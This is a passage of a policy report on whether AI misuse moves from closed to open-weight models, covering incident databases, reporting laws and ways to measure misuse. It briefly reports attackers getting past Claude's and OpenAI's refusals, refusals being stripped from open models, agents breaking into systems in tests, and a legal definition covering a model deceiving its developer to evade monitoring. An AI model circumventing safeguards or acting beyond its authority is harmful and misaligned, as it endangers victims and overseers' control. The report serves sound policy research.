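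How much misuse moves to open-weight models also depends on whether developers keep publishing capable ones. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". In the same month, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. If the final rules covered model weights, Chinese developers might have to hold back their strongest models or filter them far more thoroughly than Moonshot did.

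### People seen using several models

Investigators have seen very few people choose between models. The Zhuhai hacker is the closest case to an observed switch. OpenAI refused requests from an account it linked to the campaign, and the hacker ran the autonomous attacks with DeepSeek. But the published evidence doesn't establish that the refusals came first or that they caused the hacker to use DeepSeek, and both would have to be true for this to count as displacement. The hacker had also set up several other Chinese models, which looks more like experimenting than a reaction to one refusal.

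The attacker in the OALABS Research case stayed with closed models, whose safeguards rarely interfered. Uren notes that the attacker eventually got what he wanted every time, so he had no reason to look elsewhere. The case shows that safeguards can be too weak to push misuse to open-weight models, but it doesn't show what the attacker would have done if Claude had kept refusing.

Besides giving up or switching to an open-weight model, users can divide their work between models or return after a ban. Claude's safeguards led the operator of the life-science platform that Anthropic banned to move only its most sensitive requests to a competitor's model, and the operator was back on Claude within days of the ban.

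A single well-documented case can prove that someone switched models after being blocked, what it took, and whether the second model did the job, but not what share of blocked users switch. People who give up never carry out an attack, so outside investigators won't find them, and the cases they do find will make blocked users look more persistent than they are. Providers, by contrast, have no logs of what users do after they leave, so they may count someone who moved to a self-hosted model as stopped.

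Gateways such as OpenRouter could better measure how often people switch models after a refusal, because one customer can use both open-weight and closed models through the same account. A gateway that kept the necessary records could count how many customers had a harmful request refused and then sent it to another model, and how often the second model complied. This would miss anyone who switched to running a model on their own hardware, but it would give a minimum rate of switching, whereas the current evidence is a handful of anecdotes.

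### Marginal risk

If every blocked user would have switched to an open-weight model and done just as well, the closed model added nothing to the harm. Displacement is therefore part of marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard way to assess this risk. It compares open-weight models with closed ones and with older technology such as web search.

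Kapoor and colleagues' method starts with a specific threat, such as phishing emails aimed at particular people. An analyst estimates how much of that harm would occur without open-weight models and how well existing defences deal with it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm, assesses how easily new defences could deal with it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most lacked enough evidence to establish the added risk.

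NTIA and the *International AI Safety Report* adopted the idea, and developers were also using it by late 2026. Tse and colleagues weigh the benefits of openness against marginal risk at each stage of a model's development. They also argue that developers need a wider safety margin when they plan to publish weights, because the same capability is more likely to lead to misuse once nobody can monitor or withdraw the model. A closed developer can accept a somewhat more dangerous model if its filters and access rules work.

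How much risk a new open-weight model seems to add depends heavily on which models it is compared with. Maier reports that Moonshot defends its release of Kimi K3.1 Pro by saying the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But filters and account bans may keep criminals from using the full capabilities of those closed models, so it is fairer to compare K3.1 Pro with models criminals could actually use. One of these, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, was already available and scored higher on Moonshot's test, so K3.1 Pro seems to add little risk. DeepSeek could make the same argument about its own next model by pointing to K3.1 Pro. Bengio and colleagues fear that a series of small steps like these could add up to a large risk.

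The OALABS attacker copied the web developer's Claude setup in February 2026. Claude may have given him something then that he could not have got from an open-weight model, even if Uren is right that he could have by June. The first open-weight model known to match Opus 4.5 on UK AISI's short tasks came out in about April, five months after Opus 4.5. Kimi 2.5 was available in January, but Uren cites an evaluation that found it weaker than Opus 4.5 at discovering and exploiting flaws.

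| Harm | What one more closed service adds | What one more open-weight model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and scam messages | Very little, unless it is easier to use | Very little; old models can already write them |
| Break-ins through known flaws | Less each month, as open-weight models catch up | Little, unless it is much cheaper or easier to run |
| Exploits for new flaws | Possibly a great deal, if it leads the field and its safeguards fail | Possibly a great deal, if it is the first of its ability without monitoring |
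| Sexual images without consent | A great deal in Grok's case | A great deal in Stable Diffusion's case, and probably less from later image models of similar quality |

The Grok case shows why marginal risk should not be judged by capability alone. A skilled user of an open-weight model could already have made most of the images Grok produced. But Grok made them easier to create and gave users an audience, which was enough to produce millions of images. An open-weight model that runs on an ordinary laptop could likewise add more harm than a more capable one that needs a rack of servers.

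Safeguards can also be worth having when misuse is nearly certain to move to open-weight models, as long as the move takes time. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, and GLM-5.3 arrived roughly five months later. UK AISI calls such a gap preparation time. The value of the delay depends on how much defenders get done before it ends.

### Defensive uses

Open-weight models also help defenders, so an assessment of marginal risk that leaves this out will be too pessimistic. When a closed model refused to help analyse the July break-in, Hugging Face switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2. Uren points to the security researchers Niels Provos and Karsten Nohl as evidence that specialists are getting better at finding bugs with open-weight models, even models less capable than the best closed ones. UK AISI needs model weights for some of its safety research.

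Defenders can run open-weight models without sending confidential code or attack logs to another company, and no provider can change or withdraw the copy they depend on. When Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, anyone who had built a security tool around it would have had to find a replacement. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. This is plausible, but it is a prediction from a company with an interest in promoting open weights.

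The largest published defensive result comes from a closed model. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. No comparable total exists for open-weight models, but as with misuse, that may be due more to differences in record-keeping than to differences in use. A hospital that checks its software with a self-hosted model has nobody to report to, so both harmful and beneficial uses of self-hosted models are likely to be under-recorded.

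Finding a flaw protects people only once they install the fix, and attackers can use the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users and identify the flaws they addressed. The model built working exploits for six versions of the browser at a cost of about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. This was a controlled test with no victims. But fixes for thousands of newly found flaws could give attackers thousands of leads, so the benefit to defenders depends on how quickly the fixes reach users.

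## Incident databases and reporting laws

Gateways and hosting companies don't publish most of the records that would show how people misuse each kind of model. Public databases of AI incidents are a limited substitute because they mostly collect news stories, which often don't identify the model. Governments have begun to require reports from developers, but the new laws cover very little of the misuse that companies and outside investigators have documented.

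### How three databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harm involving AI. American law requires the aviation industry to report incidents, according to the database, but reporting to the database is voluntary. It depends on submissions from the public and experts, and MIT warns that the quality and detail of these reports vary.

The database labels each incident with the developer, the deployer (whoever used the system), the systems involved and the people harmed. These labels help readers find every incident linked to Anthropic or OpenAI, but they don't include whether a model's weights were public or whether the user reached it through a company's service.

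MIT's *How is AI harming us?* explains that the *AI Incident Tracker* takes its 1,600 records from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to sort them by risk, cause, harm and severity. The tracker tags 51 per cent of incidents as intentional, so a count of all incidents would mix misuse with many accidents. MIT describes no category for a model's openness or form of access.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers compared the automatic labels with human judgements on ten incidents. Ten is too few to establish accuracy, because a classifier that was wrong one time in five would still get all ten right about 11 per cent of the time.

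The OECD's monitor uses software to find AI incidents and hazards in news articles. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify the AI-related events as incidents, in which AI led to actual harm, or hazards, in which it plausibly could have. If the articles about an event point to different labels, the monitor uses the most common one. Another model writes the title, summary and other details from three of the articles. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* states that the organisation does not independently verify the news it uses.

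The monitor adds articles to an event for up to four days, and the OECD says later articles are likely to be misclassified as a separate event. Four days can be too short to learn which model was involved. The first articles about the Hugging Face break-in did not identify a model, and OpenAI's announcement five days later could have been recorded as a second event. The software also searches for similar events to merge, which may prevent some of these duplicates.

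### How a news story becomes an incident

The January 2026 scan by SentinelLABS and Censys counted exposed computers running open-weight models, not crimes. *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws*, an OECD incident monitor entry based on a news story about the scan, claims that hackers were exploiting "thousands" of open-source models. The monitor classifies the story as an incident rather than a hazard on the grounds that harm had already occurred, although its explanation acknowledges that the article "does not describe a single discrete incident."

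The entry counts as one incident, although it includes no victim, offender or date of an event. Anyone using the monitor to count open-weight misuse would count this scan the same as a break-in.

The second entry, on TeamT5's claim that Chinese state-linked groups had doubled their attacks, names only DeepSeek in its title, but the OECD monitor's explanation of the classification also mentions Claude Code and ChatGPT. A researcher would record an open-weight case from the title alone but a mixed case after reading the explanation. Either way, the count would not measure attacks, because the story covered several hacking groups and an unknown number of victims.

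Both entries list the industries affected, the kinds of harm and the task the AI performed. Neither has a field for which model was used, whether it was open or closed, or how it was accessed, so a researcher has to look for these details in the text, which the software wrote.

The OECD's own study, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, uses the data more cautiously. It sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks how each theme's share of media coverage rises and falls. Describing coverage is a reasonable use of news data, because a rise in entries about DeepSeek could mean either that hackers were using it more or that editors had become more interested in Chinese AI.

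People also have to decide what counts as one incident. The OECD has one entry for the break-ins during Anthropic's tests, whereas the AI Incident Database has three, one for each model involved. But it uses a single entry for extortion campaigns, North Korean job fraud and ransomware sales, apparently because Anthropic disclosed them together. Its dates can also be misleading. It dates all three test break-ins to 30 July 2026, although the earliest happened in April.

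### A small count by model

The AI Incident Database's page on *AI agent systems* lists incidents involving AI agents and the companies, people and software connected with them. Of the first 29 different incidents on the page, nine were fairly clear cases of misuse. Three were hard to classify, including a security firm's use of agents to get into Anthropic's business systems. The other 17 were not misuse by a user, and most of these were accidents, such as agents deleting someone's files.

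| Misuse incident | Model or tool named on the page | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage campaign | Claude Code | Closed |
| Extortion, North Korean job fraud and ransomware sales | None, but Anthropic reported the misuse | Closed, presumably Claude |
| JADEPUFFER ransomware | None | Unknown |
| Thailand's finance ministry | Hermes Agent | Unknown |
| Taiwanese government systems | OpenClaw | Unknown |
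| Healthcare organisations in Argentina | None | Unknown |
| South Korean financial institutions | ARTEX | Unknown |
| Emergency dispatch records in Taipei | BOSSAI | Unknown |
| Cryptocurrency exchange Binance | "Internal AI tool" | Unknown |

Of the nine cases, two involved closed models, none was identified as involving an open-weight model, and seven involved models of unknown type. The open-weight share could therefore be anywhere from zero to 78 per cent. Both closed cases came from Anthropic's own disclosures, so this small sample partly repeats the company threat reports.

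The full records, or the news stories behind them, may name more models. The nine cases also don't represent the whole database, because the page shows at most two incidents for each role that a related company or person played, and its focus on agents leaves out most image abuse and fraud. Four of the seven unknown cases name an agent framework or other tool, and the database can list the maker of such a tool as the "developer". Even a larger count by developer could therefore mix makers of tools such as OpenClaw with makers of models such as OpenAI.

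### What developers must report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Both laws apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's law is already in force, and New York's reporting duty begins on 1 January 2027.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Only one, harm from a "catastrophic risk" that materializes, clearly covers misuse by ordinary users. Two others are tampering with or stealing a model's weights and losing control of a model, if either causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

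To count as a catastrophe, a single incident must contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage or lost property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) uses the same definitions.

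Almost none of the misuse documented so far would qualify. The attacker in the OALABS Research case breached at least 14 companies with Claude's help, but nothing published suggests a billion dollars in losses, and the attacker was directing Claude. Grok's sexualised images don't fit any of the four definitions. The Binance breach, which the AI Incident Database lists at $6.34 billion, would meet the financial threshold if that sum was lost, but it would count only if a sufficiently large model had carried out the theft without meaningful human oversight.

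*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents either. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, had proposed a broader one, but the governor vetoed it. Wiener called the result a mistake. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

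The European Union's rules cover much more. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which sets firm deadlines.

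Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a developer has two days to report that its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model contributed, directly or indirectly.

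| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a finding or reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Urgent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline in the code |
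| Does a user's cyberattack count? | Only at catastrophic scale and without meaningful human oversight | The same | Probably, if the breach is serious |
| Must the report name the model? | Not expressly | Not expressly | Yes, under the code |
| Can the public read reports? | No, only a yearly summary from 2027 | No, only a yearly summary from 2028 | No, confidentiality rules apply |

The code's wording seems to include users who commit crimes, though it doesn't explicitly discuss them. It covers cyberattacks, and the developer must eventually explain which inputs led to the harmful output and how anyone got around the safeguards. GTG-1002's break-ins to government and infrastructure targets would probably have qualified. However, the code's glossary doesn't define a "serious" breach, and the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents deals with high-risk AI systems,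 not general-purpose models.

None of these laws will give researchers individual cases to read. California and New York exempt the reports from their public-records laws. From 2027 California must publish a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information. The law doesn't require the summary to separate open-weight from closed models. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires a similar summary starting a year later. Both states could add that breakdown, although with only two or three incidents a year it might reveal which company was involved.

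### What could an open-weight developer report?

Each of these duties depends on what the developer knows. If a hacker uses DeepSeek's own service, as the hacker in Zhuhai did, DeepSeek has the requests and could investigate. If someone else hosts the model, the host has the logs, but California's law gives the reporting duty to the developer, which may never hear of the incident.

The same law seems to leave out people who remove a model's refusals. It defines a frontier developer as someone who used, or intends to use, the required computing power for training, and removing refusals takes only a tiny fraction of that. Small image models that run on a home computer almost certainly fall below the American and European thresholds too, so their developers wouldn't have to report the abuse even if they knew about it. California encourages reports about smaller models but doesn't require them.

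Open-weight developers can still learn of some misuse. The code requires companies that sign it to check police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for users and other companies to report problems. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the code, also lists monitoring public forums and known malware as possible methods. Alibaba, for example, could have learned from published analyses that the LameHug malware used Qwen.

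If developers relied on incident databases to find cases, they would mostly send the AI Office cases that were already public, because those databases draw on news stories. For self-hosted models, a reporting duty can add detail to known cases, but it will rarely uncover new ones.

Enforcement could distort the comparison further. In California, every developer above the computing threshold must report, but the state can fine only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up to $1 million per violation. Some open-weight developers may earn less than that, and Chinese ones may be hard for the state to pursue. If closed American companies report and others don't, official records will show more incidents with closed models regardless of which models are misused more often.

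### Recording the model in every investigation

Security firms and police could add a few standard fields to their existing records of break-ins for the model and version, whether its weights were public, how the attacker accessed it, what it did, and how sure the investigator was. The fields would need to allow "unknown" as an answer, because investigators who couldn't identify the model might otherwise enter the name of the agent framework.

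These records would be more useful if they came from one sample of break-ins, chosen before anyone knew whether AI was involved. An incident-response firm could take 500 consecutive cases and search each for traces of every common model and tool, including programs for self-hosting. That would avoid the problem with Talos' study, which started from machines running particular coding tools. If the firm could identify a model in 50 of the cases, an open-weight share of 40 per cent would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

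Investigators would still identify some models more easily than others, but an experiment could measure the difference. Testers could stage similar break-ins on a practice network, some with Claude and some with a self-hosted model, and give the evidence to investigators who didn't know which model was used in each. If investigators identified the model in 24 of 40 Claude cases and four of 40 self-hosted ones, Claude would be six times as easy to identify, and researchers could correct the real sample for that. Criminals may hide their traces better than testers do, so the correction would be approximate.

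### Estimating what two lists missed

Researchers could also apply the overlap method separately to open-weight and closed models. For each, they would estimate the total number of attacks by multiplying the lengths of two lists of attacks and dividing by the number of attacks that appear on both lists.

For a comparison of open-weight and closed models, neither list should depend on a developer's logs. One could come from firms that investigate victims' computers and the other from researchers who find attackers' exposed servers. Here is an invented example:

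| | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks found by response firms | 60 | 20 |
| Attacks found on exposed servers | 30 | 15 |
| Attacks on both lists | 12 | 2 |
| Different attacks found | 78 | 33 |
| Estimated total | 150 | 150 |
| Estimated number that both lists missed | 72 | 117 |

The lists contain more than twice as many closed-model attacks as open-weight attacks, but the estimated totals are equal. A much smaller share of the open-weight attacks appears on both lists, which suggests that each list missed more of them.

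The open-weight estimate depends on only two matches, though. One more would lower it to 100, and one fewer would raise it to 300. Researchers would need much longer lists to tell which total was larger.

The method also assumes that investigators have correctly identified the kind of model used and that both lists cover the same places and months. Even if they have and the lists match, the estimates would be too low, because careless attackers are more likely to appear on both lists. If careful attackers tend to self-host, the undercount will be larger for open-weight models. A third list, perhaps from computers seized by police, would help researchers test for this pattern.

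The estimate also leaves out cases that could never appear on either list, such as when someone uses a self-hosted model only to write code.

The public databases can't provide the two independent lists the method needs. MIT's records all come from the AI Incident Database, so the overlap would be complete and the estimate of missed incidents would be zero. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor are separate, but both depend heavily on the news, so a widely reported case is likely to appear in both.

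### Figures from hosting companies

Hosting companies could help researchers calculate misuse rates from reported cases by publishing the number of monthly requests and active accounts for each model, broken down by broad purpose, such as coding, conversation and image generation. The EU's code already asks developers to describe to the AI Office how people have used their models, but it doesn't require these figures.

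Hosts could apply the same definition of misuse to a random sample of sessions and publish only the totals, which would protect customers' privacy. If one service had one misuse case in 10,000 sessions and another had two, researchers would need to sample roughly 230,000 sessions from each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

People couldn't read that many conversations, so software would have to pick out the suspicious ones. At the lower rate, even software that flagged only one innocent session in 1,000 would produce ten false alarms for every real case. Human reviewers would have to check the flagged sessions, and some of the rest to see what the software had missed. If DeepSeek, OpenAI and several independent hosts used the same procedure, they could produce the first real comparison of misuse rates between closed and hosted open-weight models. Services that keep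 no records could take part only by checking requests as they arrived.
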